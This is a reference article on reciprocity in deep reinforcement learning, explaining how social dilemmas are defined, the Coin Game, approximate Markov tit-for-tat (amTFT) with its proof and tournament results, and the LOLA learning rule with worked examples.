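# Reciprocity in deep reinforcement learning: approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) and Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA)

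## Social dilemmas played over many steps, and two ways to define them

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, although all of them end up worse off when everyone does so. Game theorists have mostly studied such situations through small games with a single choice per round: cooperate or defect. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, makes the problem harder. An agent that walks around a grid or plays a video game makes hundreds of small moves, and none of them carries the label "cooperate". (Deep reinforcement learning is the same thing with a neural network choosing the moves, which lets the agent cope with far more situations than anyone could list.)

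In 2017 two groups developed ways for an agent to sustain cooperation with a partner that has its own interests. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018), a Facebook AI Research paper first released in 2017, introduced approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), a strategy that responds to a partner's cheating within a single game. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a learning rule that accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns next. The same year, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, named many-step dilemmas "sequential social dilemmas" and gave a test for recognising them. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a different definition, and the two definitions do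 not always agree.

### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

Both definitions start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In Leibo and colleagues' version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection, unlike mutual cooperation, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

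The payoffs are R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier moves. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton suggested a strategy for this game called tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich give four reasons for its popularity. Defectors cannot keep exploiting it, and it earns the full cooperative payoff with other conditional cooperators. It offers a way back to cooperation after an accidental defection. It is also easy to explain, so a partner can work out that cheating will not benefit them. Lerer and Peysakhovich say that an agent "solves" a social dilemma if it has these four properties.

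### States, policies and coins

Tit-for-tat has no obvious meaning in a game whose moves, such as "left", are not clearly cooperation or defection. The usual model for such games is the Markov game, which moves through a series of states. In each state both players act, and their joint action determines each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A Q-value is the total future reward, usually with later rewards discounted, that a player can expect from taking a given action now if the players follow given policies afterwards. Researchers often train policies by self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself or against a partner that learns alongside it.

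Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their strategy on a Markov game called Coins, which later authors usually call the Coin Game. Two players, each with a colour, move up, down, left or right on a 5 × 5 board. When there is no coin on the board, one appears with probability 0.1 per step, with its position and one of the two colours chosen at random. A player who steps on a coin of either colour gets 1 point. If the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

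A player who takes a partner's coin gains 1 and costs the partner 2, so the pair loses 1. The pair does best when each player leaves the other's coins alone, but each is always tempted to take them. Suppose both players grab every coin they can and are equally quick. Each coin brings its taker 1, and half the time it has the other player's colour and costs that player 2. On average, a coin is then worth 1 − ½ × 2 = 0 to the pair and, by symmetry, 0 to each player. If both take only their own colour, each earns an average of half a point per coin. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) work out the same two averages in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, and the documentation of *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library for multi-agent learning, also gives the average of zero for players who take every coin.

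Raw scores from different papers are not comparable because the rest of the game has changed since 2017, although the payoffs of 1 and −2 have not. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 3 × 3 board whose edges wrap around, with one coin of each colour always present and episodes of 16 steps. The original games lasted 500 steps on average in training.

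### Leibo's test: play the policies against each other

Leibo and colleagues objected that the prisoner's dilemma treats cooperation as a single act. They argued that in real life cooperation is a property of policies and comes in degrees, and that people have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to do so. They wanted to keep the incentives of small games like this one but drop the one-shot choice.

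Their method is to turn the long game back into a small one by experiment. The researcher picks a set of policies that count as cooperating and a separate set that count as defecting. Pairs drawn from these sets then play whole episodes: cooperator with cooperator, cooperator with defector, defector with defector. The average total rewards fill the four cells of an empirical payoff matrix. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, the matrix satisfies all of these conditions:

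- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- T > R or P > S, or both.

Leibo and colleagues call T > R "greed", because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and P > S "fear", because a player who expects the partner to defect does better by defecting too. Greed alone gives the game of Chicken, fear alone gives the stag hunt, and both together give the prisoner's dilemma. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) still sorts dilemmas this way.

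Cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring some behaviour, such as how often a player attacks, and setting two thresholds to separate cooperative policies from defecting ones. Policies that fall between the thresholds belong to neither set. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) instead uses the language model GPT-6-Luna for both sets, with prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model to care about the whole group or only about its own score. Both of that paper's environments pass the test. This procedure is usable, but its result depends on the chosen definition of cooperation as well as on the game.

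### Lerer and Peysakhovich's test: can cooperation be an equilibrium?

Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition requires less judgment from the researcher. They call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two players' expected rewards, and they call a game a social dilemma if no cooperative pair is an equilibrium. That is, if one player commits to always cooperating, the other can earn more by exploiting that commitment.

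The word "always" rules out strategies such as Grim Trigger, which cooperates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma until the partner defects once and then defects forever. Two Grim players cooperate throughout and neither can gain by defecting, so they get cooperative payoffs in equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich do not count this as a cooperative equilibrium, because Grim does not cooperate in every state; it relies on a threat to defect that it never has to carry out. If they did count it, the repeated prisoner's dilemma would not qualify as a social dilemma.

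Lerer and Peysakhovich chose to maximize the sum of both players' payoffs because their games are symmetric, and they acknowledge that people also care about how a total is divided. Applying amTFT to unequal players would require choosing another target first.

### Where the definitions part

The three textbook games below use the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues print. The Coin Game's figures are average total scores from the tournament that Lerer and Peysakhovich report in their appendix. (The captions under their two tables, for Coins and for a version of Pong, are swapped. The headers are right, and agree with the main text.)

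| Game | R | T | S | P | Leibo and colleagues | Lerer and Peysakhovich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Dilemma (greed and fear) | Dilemma |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Dilemma (greed) | Dilemma |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Dilemma (fear) | Not a dilemma |
| Coin Game | 68 | 109 | −56 | 2 | Dilemma (greed and fear) | Dilemma |

In the stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate catch a stag and get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare alone gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both go after hares, they get 1 each. These payoffs meet Leibo's conditions, since 4 > 1, 4 > 0, 8 > 3, and P > S (1 > 0). But hunting the stag together, which maximises the joint payoff, is an equilibrium, because a player who deserts the other drops from 4 to 3. The game is therefore not a social dilemma by Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition.

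The choice of definition matters because different dilemmas need different remedies. In a stag hunt, each player needs some assurance that the other will turn up. Punishing deserters adds little, because they already lose something by deserting. Tit-for-tat and the strategies derived from it address greed instead.

A game can also be a dilemma by Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition but not by Leibo's. If the temptation in the table's prisoner's dilemma rises from 4 to 7, T + S = 7 exceeds 2R = 6, so the game fails Leibo's third condition. The joint payoff is now largest when one player exploits the other, but the exploited player would rather defect and get 1 than cooperate and get 0. No pair of policies that maximises the joint payoff is therefore an equilibrium, which meets Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition. Their theory of amTFT still doesn't cover this game, because it assumes that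 any cooperative policy for one player maximises the joint payoff when paired with any cooperative policy for the other. Here the players would first have to settle who gets exploited.

The Coin Game is a social dilemma under both definitions. By this reference's own calculation, the tournament scores pass Leibo's test by wide margins: 68 > 2, 68 > −56, 136 > 53, 109 > 68 and 2 > −56. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, with both greed and fear. It also meets Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition, since a player facing a committed cooperator can raise its score from 68 to 109 by taking every coin. This lowers the cooperator's score from 68 to −56, so the player gains 41 points and the cooperator loses 124.

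Other researchers have reached the same conclusion using their own policies. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) checks the Coin Game with a Schelling diagram, which plots the payoffs of cooperating and of defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. The diagram is used with a version of Leibo's definition for any number of players, set out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023). That version keeps greed and fear but drops the third condition. Altmann and colleagues (2026) and Lee and colleagues (2026) simply call the Coin Game a sequential social dilemma.

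Coins is also part of DeepMind's Melting Pot, a suite of more than 50 multi-agent environments for testing how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0*, by Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues including Leibo (2022), credits Lerer and Peysakhovich for the game and notes that its incentives resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma. Some of the test partners always cooperate or always defect, and against them an agent scores best by taking coins of either colour. Others reciprocate. A harsh reciprocator responds to a single stolen coin by taking every coin it can for 100 steps, while a generous one retaliates for 150 steps, but only after three thefts within 150 steps. Against reciprocators an agent does best by taking only coins of its own colour, so no single fixed habit is the best reply to every partner.

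### What emerges, and what an agent should do

The two papers define dilemmas differently partly because they have different aims. Leibo and colleagues take what they call a "descriptive" view, which asks what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule, rather than a "prescriptive" view, which asks what an agent should do. Their agents are independent learners, each of which treats the other as part of the environment. Lerer and Peysakhovich take the prescriptive view and try to design a single agent that does well with an unfamiliar partner.

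The descriptive work produced some findings that the small games could not have. In Gathering, one of Leibo and colleagues' two games, players earn 1 for each apple they collect and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while after two hits. Hits earn no reward themselves, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million training steps, agents were highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or hits removed a rival for a long time, and more peaceful where apples were plentiful. The payoff matrices that passed the test were mostly prisoner's dilemmas.

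In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and each gets a larger reward if both are nearby when the prey is caught. A bigger group bonus or a wider capture radius led to more joint hunts. Depending on the settings, the payoff matrix was that of Chicken, a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

Agents that discounted the future less defected more readily in both games. This is the opposite of what tit-for-tat would suggest, since a player who defects against it loses the partner's cooperation later. Leibo and colleagues explain the Gathering result by describing an attack as an investment. Removing a rival brings no reward now but more apples later, so patient agents value it more. Patience seems to help cooperation only if the partner will answer defection with defection, and nothing in this training required agents to do that.

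Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where aiming a beam is harder to learn than picking apples, and less in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma as their payoff matrix, and the matrix does not capture this difference.

### Why selfish training is not enough

Self-interested agents need some memory to discover tit-for-tat by themselves. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that a player who sees only the current screen of the Coin Game cannot tell whether the partner has been stealing, and so cannot reward a partner who hasn't. Memory makes reciprocity possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium and training may still end there.

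They ran an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma to see how often it does, under conditions that favoured cooperation. Each learner could see what both players had done in the previous round, and every game began as if both had just cooperated. Each game had a 5% chance of ending after each round, so games lasted about 20 rounds on average. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received the temptation payoff, w, and the cooperator lost 1.5 times w. The value of w varied from run to run, but mutual cooperation always gave the highest combined payoff. The learners used policy gradient, a standard method that makes an action more likely when good rewards follow it.

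The agents could have learned tit-for-tat, Grim Trigger, or Pavlov, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same choice. But cooperation emerged robustly only at a payoff setting where cooperating was the better move whatever the partner did, so the game was no longer a social dilemma. According to Lerer and Peysakhovich, people in laboratory experiments find cooperative strategies at payoffs like those in the other runs.

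Their explanation is that mutual defection often has the larger basin of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to it. This could happen because an untrained partner's moves hardly depend on what the learner did last round, so defecting brings an immediate gain and no punishment. Both learners would then drift towards defection before either learns to reciprocate well enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

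Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that evolutionary models of the same game can end differently because a few tit-for-tat mutants can spread through a population of defectors when games are long. The mutants lose one round to each defector they meet but cooperate at length with each other. Two learners that play only each other have no third player to cooperate with. In the Coin Game, too, selfish self-play ended with both players grabbing coins of every colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocity into the agent by hand, while Foerster and colleagues changed the gradient that the learners follow.

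## Approximate Markov tit-for-tat: answering a partner's gain from cheating

Since single moves in a many-step game don't count as cooperation or defection, Lerer and Peysakhovich train one policy for cooperating and another for defecting. Their agent switches between the two during play, depending on how much its partner has gained by cheating. It can practise the game beforehand, but it plays its actual partner, a stranger, only once.

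### Building the strategy

Both policies come from self-play. For the cooperative policy, each player receives the sum of both players' rewards during training. This is equivalent to one controller choosing both players' actions to maximize a single score, so the usual convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning apply. For the defecting policy, each player receives only its own reward. Selfish self-play doesn't always converge, but if it does, the result is an equilibrium, apart from the neural networks' approximation errors.

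The agent starts the game by cooperating, and then works as follows:

1. Each turn, it compares the partner's action with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. If they match, the debit for that turn is zero.
2. If they differ, the agent simulates what would follow. It runs a batch of copies of the game from the partner's actual action and another batch from the cooperative action, with both players cooperating from then on. The debit is the difference between the partner's average total reward in the two batches.
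3. It adds the debits up. As long as the total, W, stays below a threshold T, it keeps cooperating.
4. Once W passes T, it plays the defecting policy for k turns, with k large enough that the partner loses more than α times W.
5. It sets W back to zero and cooperates again.

The debit is thus the difference between two Q-values, both of which assume that the players cooperate afterwards. It measures only the partner's gain, so a partner that lowered the agent's payoff without gaining anything itself would add nothing to the debit.

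The condition for k compares two values of V, the partner's expected discounted reward from the moment the punishment starts:

V(both cooperate) − V(both defect for k turns, then cooperate) > α × W

Lerer and Peysakhovich print the two values in reverse order in their main text. No k could satisfy that version, because the difference would be negative. The proof in their appendix has the right order.

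A higher T makes the agent more tolerant of errors in its own estimates, but lets the partner cheat a little without punishment. A higher α makes cheating less worthwhile for the partner, but makes false alarms more harmful.

### A worked example

As an example, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. T is 0, α is 2 and the discount factor is 0.96, so a reward next turn counts for 0.96 of the same reward now.

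The partner defects once and gets 0 instead of −1, so the debit is 1 and the partner has to lose more than 2 from the punishment. In each punished turn the partner gets −2 instead of −1, a loss of 1. The total loss is 1 after one turn, 1 + 0.96 = 1.96 after two, and 1 + 0.96 + 0.92 = 2.88 after three, so k = 3.

Ordinary tit-for-tat can't adjust its punishment in this way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which tit-for-tat deters cheating only if the discount factor is at least 2/3. At 0.6, a partner earns 7.5 by always cooperating and 7.81 by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, needs a discount factor of only 1/2. But amTFT can also deter cheating at 0.6, by defecting for three turns. A partner that cheats once, defects during those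 three turns and then cooperates would earn 5 from cheating, 1.18 during the punishment and 0.97 afterwards, for a total of 7.15, which is less than the 7.5 from always cooperating.

### Why cheating doesn't pay

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under certain assumptions, this works in general. Let d* be the most that a partner can gain, in any state, from a single departure from the cooperative policy, and let δ be the discount factor. Theorem 1 applies when, in every state, the partner would lose more than d*/δ if play switched from permanent cooperation to permanent defection. Then even an all-knowing partner does best by cooperating whenever amTFT cooperates and defecting whenever amTFT defects. If the game starts in cooperation and there is no noise, both players keep cooperating forever.

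In the worked example, the loss from permanent defection is 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 and d*/δ is about 1.04, so the condition holds easily. In any repeated prisoner's dilemma, the condition requires exactly as much patience as grim trigger does.

The proof treats the partner's problem as a one-player game whose state includes the number of punished turns still to come. In such a game, a policy is optimal if no single change of action helps in any state, so the proof only needs to check deviations during punishment and during cooperation. During punishment, the partner has no better reply than the defecting policy, by assumption. During cooperation, a deviation gains at most d*. A long enough punishment makes the partner lose more than d*/δ, because the loss comes arbitrarily close to the loss from defecting forever. The punishment starts one turn after the deviation, so the partner discounts the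 loss once by δ, which still leaves it above d*.

The theorem assumes exact policies and Q-values, which no trained network provides. It also assumes that cooperative policies are exchangeable (any two work together) and that every pair divides the total in the same way. Finally, it assumes that the defecting policy remains the partner's best reply throughout a punishment of any length. If the partner had a better reply, the agent would overestimate how much each turn of punishment hurts the partner and stop punishing too early. To fix this, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest training another learner against an agent that defects for k turns and then cooperates, and using that learner's results to set k.

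### The tournament

To test the strategy with real networks, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents of each kind on the Coin Game and 18 pairs of each kind on a modified version of Atari Pong. They then ran each pairing of strategies 1,000 times. Each Coin Game score below is for the strategy on the left playing against the one at the top.

| | Cooperator | Defector | amTFT | Grim trigger |
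|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
| Grim trigger | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

When playing a copy of itself, amTFT earns 63 of the 68 available. A partner does about twice as well by cooperating with it (65) as by defecting (32). amTFT is only partly protected against defectors. It scores −14 against one, much better than the unconditional cooperator's −56 but worse than the 2 it could get by always defecting.

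The baseline is grim trigger, adapted from a method for repeated games by Enrique Munoz de Cote and Michael Littman. A grim trigger agent defects for the rest of the game as soon as its partner's action differs from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. Two such agents earn 2 each, no better than two defectors, because separately trained cooperators don't make identical moves. One may go left and then up to reach its coin when the other expected up and then left, and grim trigger treats this as defection. amTFT instead measures how much the partner gained by the different move. On average, that gain is zero, so amTFT keeps cooperating.

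In the modified Pong, the agents see only pixels. Whoever scores gets 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the pair does best if nobody scores, and cooperators learn to hit the ball gently back and forth. amTFT averages −2 points when paired with itself, compared with −7 for two defectors. The evidence that amTFT rewards cooperation is weaker than in the Coin Game. According to the main text, a partner gains 2.5 points by cooperating rather than defecting, but in the full results in the appendix, the partner gets −4 either way.

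### Teaching a selfish learner

The tournament partners were already trained, but Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired fixed strategies ("teachers") with a selfish learner that started from scratch. This is a harder test because the learner can search for any way to cheat.

In the Coin Game, learners paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. Learners paired with a defector also learned to take every coin, but slowly, because a fully trained defector reaches the coins first and leaves a beginner little to learn from. Learners paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players scored higher. So even an agent that cares only about its own score does better with a learning partner by playing amTFT than by defecting.

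The same experiment failed in Pong. The threat of defection matters there only if the learner gives a lot of weight to distant rewards, and the training algorithm was unstable when it did. The theorem shows that cooperating is the partner's best reply, but a given learner may not find it.

### Endless games and costly simulation

In an endless game, a persistent defector can exploit amTFT infinitely often, because the agent tries cooperation again after every punishment. The defector does no better than it would by cooperating, but amTFT still loses reward on each attempt. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, which would make the attempts rarer but also make a run of false alarms increasingly damaging.

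Simulation is hard in practice because the agent needs a model of the game, including the partner's rewards, and has to run many copies of it during play. A trained network could estimate the Q-values instead, but small biases add up over hundreds of turns. The network also has to be accurate about actions that cooperators never take, such as stealing a coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich got this to work in the Coin Game by adding a second round of training, in which the learner mixed cooperative, defecting and random moves. The network-based version sustained cooperation, but not as well as simulation did.

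In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) found that long simulations made the debit so noisy that the agent often punished innocent partners. They switched to comparing only the immediate rewards of the two actions. This suits the Coin Game, where theft is rewarded immediately, but it would miss cheating that brings rewards later.

### When the partner's actions are hidden

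amTFT can't compute a debit for an action it doesn't see. In Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, the same two researchers offer a strategy for this case, which looks only at the agent's own rewards. The agent compares its score so far with a threshold, set from simulated games a little below what mutual cooperation would bring. Above the threshold it cooperates, and below it, it defects. A partner who has cheated can speed up the return to cooperation by giving the agent some extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize".

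In their test game, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 and mature fish 3, and fish mature as they swim across, so cooperating means letting the young ones go. The consequentialist agents cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that cooperating with such an agent is better in the long run than defecting, as long as average rewards don't depend on where the game started.

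In ordinary Pong, where everything is visible, the consequentialist agent did about as well as amTFT and needed less computation. (Partners gained 2.6 points by cooperating with amTFT in these games, which supports the original paper's figure of 2.5 over the one in its appendix.) Judging by results worked less well when Peysakhovich and Lerer made the penalty random, so that a player who conceded a point lost 20 points with probability 0.1 instead of 2 points every time. The average loss is the same, but a victim may take a long time to notice that its partner is defecting. In games of 1,000 steps, partners of the consequentialist agent earned 5.7 points more by defecting, while partners of amTFT still earned 2.5 more by cooperating. But amTFT did worse when paired with a copy of itself, scoring −3.6 compared with the consequentialist agent's −0.2.

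### When the players disagree about what is fair

Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a designer can train the cooperative policy for a goal other than the highest total payoff. Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when two designers choose different goals. In their asymmetric version of the Coin Game, the players earn the highest total payoff by always collecting certain coins together, but one player benefits more. Under a cooperative policy trained for equality, the disadvantaged player therefore takes some other coins for itself. An agent trained to maximize the total treats this as cheating and punishes it.

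They scored pairs on a scale where 0 means that cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two standards. Separately trained agents with the same standard scored 0.82 when that standard was the total and 0.95 when it was equality. Agents with different standards scored 0.12 in one arrangement of the players and 0.92 in the other. The game is asymmetric, so the clash probably arises only if the disadvantaged player cares about equality. If that player cares only about the total, it takes nothing extra, so its partner has nothing to punish.

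Stastny and colleagues then gave the agent a set of acceptable standards. Before punishing, it checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another standard in the set, and if so, it picks a standard again at random. In the arrangement that had scored 0.12, making one player flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was. However, a flexible agent ends up giving way to a partner that insists on its own preferred standard. This seems hard to avoid, because an agent that accommodates every reasonable idea of fairness gives its partners a reason to hold out for the one that suits them.

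### More than two players

With more than two players, an agent may be unable to help the player who helps it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) presents a four-player coin game in which A can help only B, B only C, C only D, and D only A. The paper's agent keeps a graph of who can help whom and who is currently doing so, looks for cycles in it, and adjusts how much it helps each player.

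In the circular game, agents using the graph reached a total welfare of 65.3, close to the 67.8 of unconditional cooperators. Agents with the same kinds of policies but ordinary tit-for-tat reached 5.8, hardly better than selfish ones at 2.1. Both methods did well when the players formed two ordinary pairs. In the circular game, a partner's benefit from cooperating was 14.5 when the graph agents were told who was cooperating, but it fell to −16.0 when they had to work this out for themselves, so partners again did better by cheating. The method also needs a separate policy for every combination of players to help, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional player.

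### Learning to reciprocate

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let the agent learn reciprocity during training instead of programming the switch. They trained "imitators" alongside a selfish learner. An imitator estimates the "niceness" of each action, meaning how much it helps or harms the other player's future rewards, and is penalised when its own recent niceness differs from the selfish learner's. The selfish learner then finds that its bad behaviour is reciprocated.

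In the Coin Game this improved on selfish training but fell short of amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think that amTFT's abrupt switch gives a learner a clearer signal than gradual imitation does. But their method also worked in two five-player games where amTFT would be hard to use. In one of them, Cleanup, apples grow only if players clean a river, so the group does best when some clean and others eat. Many policies maximise the group's total reward, differing in who cleans, and amTFT gives no way to choose among them. Cooperation in Cleanup soon collapsed when Eccles and colleagues took a selfish learner that had become cooperative and trained it further with copies of itself and no imitators.

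*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) turns something like amTFT's debit into a reward. The agent keeps a running balance of how much another player has helped or harmed it, and earns a bonus for actions that raise that player's expected reward when the balance is positive or lower it when the balance is negative.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) keeps the programmed switch between cooperation and defection but needs neither prior training nor knowledge of the partner's rewards. The agent estimates the partner's expected return by swapping the two players' roles in its own Q-function. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own expected return, and a defecting policy by subtracting it. It defects for a fixed number of turns when its own losses from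 the partner's actions, rather than the partner's gains, grow too large.

Morri and colleagues paired this agent with PPO, a standard selfish learning algorithm. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two PPO learners earned a combined 2 points per round out of a possible 6. PPO and the switching agent, both learning, earned a combined 5.99. The switching was essential, because a version of the agent that always cooperated earned 0.7 while PPO earned 3.7. In the repeated stag hunt, unconditional cooperation alone raised the pair's total from 4 to about 6.7, and switching raised it to 7.98.

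In a small two-player version of Cleanup, switching didn't clearly help. Total welfare was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the one that always cooperated, but the results varied enough between the five runs that this order could be due to chance. The switching agent punished its partner mostly by zapping it, which put the partner out of action for five rounds that it might have spent cleaning the river.

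## Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness: steering a partner's next update

amTFT reacts when a partner has cheated. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed how the agent learns instead. A LOLA agent wants only its own reward, but it assumes that its partner is learning too, and it chooses its updates partly for their effect on what the partner will learn next. The agent has no separate cooperative policy, and nothing in the rule mentions cooperation.

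### From the naive step to LOLA's rule

Suppose that two agents follow policies with parameters θ₁ and θ₂. (For a neural network, the parameters are its weights.) V₁ is the total discounted reward that agent 1 can expect when these two policies meet, and V₂ is the same for agent 2. A naive learner takes a small step in the direction that raises its own reward fastest:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁

Here δ is the step size. The derivative holds θ₂ fixed, so the agent treats its partner as part of the environment. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), the blog post that announced LOLA, compares a partner treated this way to a tree.

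But the partner is about to take a step too. LOLA assumes that this will be a naive step, Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the partner's step size. Agent 1 then tries to maximise its return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (∂V₁/∂θ₂)ᵀ Δθ₂

Agent 1 now differentiates this with respect to its own parameters. Δθ₂ depends on θ₁ as well, because what the partner learns depends on how agent 1 plays. The result has three parts:

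- the naive gradient, ∂V₁/∂θ₁;
- the effect of θ₁ on how much agent 1 benefits from a given step by the partner;
- the effect of θ₁ on the partner's step itself.

Foerster and colleagues kept the naive gradient and the effect on the partner's step, and dropped the remaining part. This gives LOLA's rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂)ᵀ ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

In the extra term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how agent 1's return changes with the partner's policy, and therefore which changes in that policy would benefit agent 1. The second derivative, ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂, measures how the partner's own gradient changes with agent 1's policy, which is agent 1's influence over the partner's learning. Their product gives the direction in which agent 1 should change its policy so that the partner's self-interested update also benefits agent 1. If η is zero, the extra term disappears and LOLA becomes naive learning.

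*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that predict the partner's next step but treat it as fixed, to see which part of the update matters for cooperation. These agents use the part that LOLA drops and leave out the part it keeps, which is the agent's influence on the partner's step. They mostly defected in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Predicting what a partner will learn is therefore not enough for cooperation, and the agent also has to account for its own influence on that learning.

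The rule assumes that the partner is a naive learner with learning rate η. *COLA* (2022), a later paper on the method's consistency, points out that η may differ from the partner's real learning rate. The assumption of naive learning is also false whenever two LOLA agents meet, because each is using LOLA.

### A small example

The following example, written for this reference, uses the prisoner's dilemma from the amTFT example. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

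The partner cooperates at random in a fraction y of the rounds. Agent 1 remembers the last round. It cooperates with probability a if the partner has just defected, and with probability a + r if the partner has just cooperated. Overall, it cooperates at a rate of a + r·y. The number a stands for unconditional cooperation and r for reciprocity, so tit-for-tat has a = 0 and r = 1. The average rewards per round are

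V₁ = −2 − (a + r·y) + 2y

V₂ = −2 − y + 2(a + r·y)

The naive gradient is −1 on a and −y on r. Both are negative, so a naive learner gives up both kinds of cooperation.

Agent 1's reward rises by 2 − r for each unit of y, because agent 1 gains 2 from the partner's cooperation and loses r by returning it. The partner's gradient on y is 2r − 1, which rises by 2 for each unit of r and doesn't depend on a. LOLA's extra term multiplies these two rates of change by η, so it adds 2η(2 − r) to the gradient on r and nothing to the gradient on a.

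If y = 0.2, r = 0 and η = 0.1, the naive gradient on r is −0.2 and the extra term is 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, for a total of +0.2. Reciprocity now grows, while the gradient on unconditional cooperation stays at −1. Unconditional cooperation benefits the partner equally whether or not the partner cooperates, so it doesn't change what the partner learns. An agent without memory could adjust only its unconditional cooperation, a, and under LOLA it would defect like a naive learner.

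The sign depends on η and y. At r = 0, the gradient on r is 4η − y, so with η = 0.1 it turns negative once the partner cooperates more than 40% of the time. Reciprocating costs more when there is more cooperation to return, and a slow-learning partner offers little in exchange. Even a positive gradient doesn't bring cooperation at once. The partner's own gradient, 2r − 1, favours cooperating only when r is above one half, so at first LOLA merely slows the partner's drift towards defection. (The part that Foerster and colleagues dropped would add 0.1 to the gradient on r here, which doesn't change the sign.)

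### Estimating the rule from play

Foerster and colleagues could calculate V₁ and V₂ exactly for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but nobody can do that for a game like Coins, where agents have to estimate the derivatives from games they have played.

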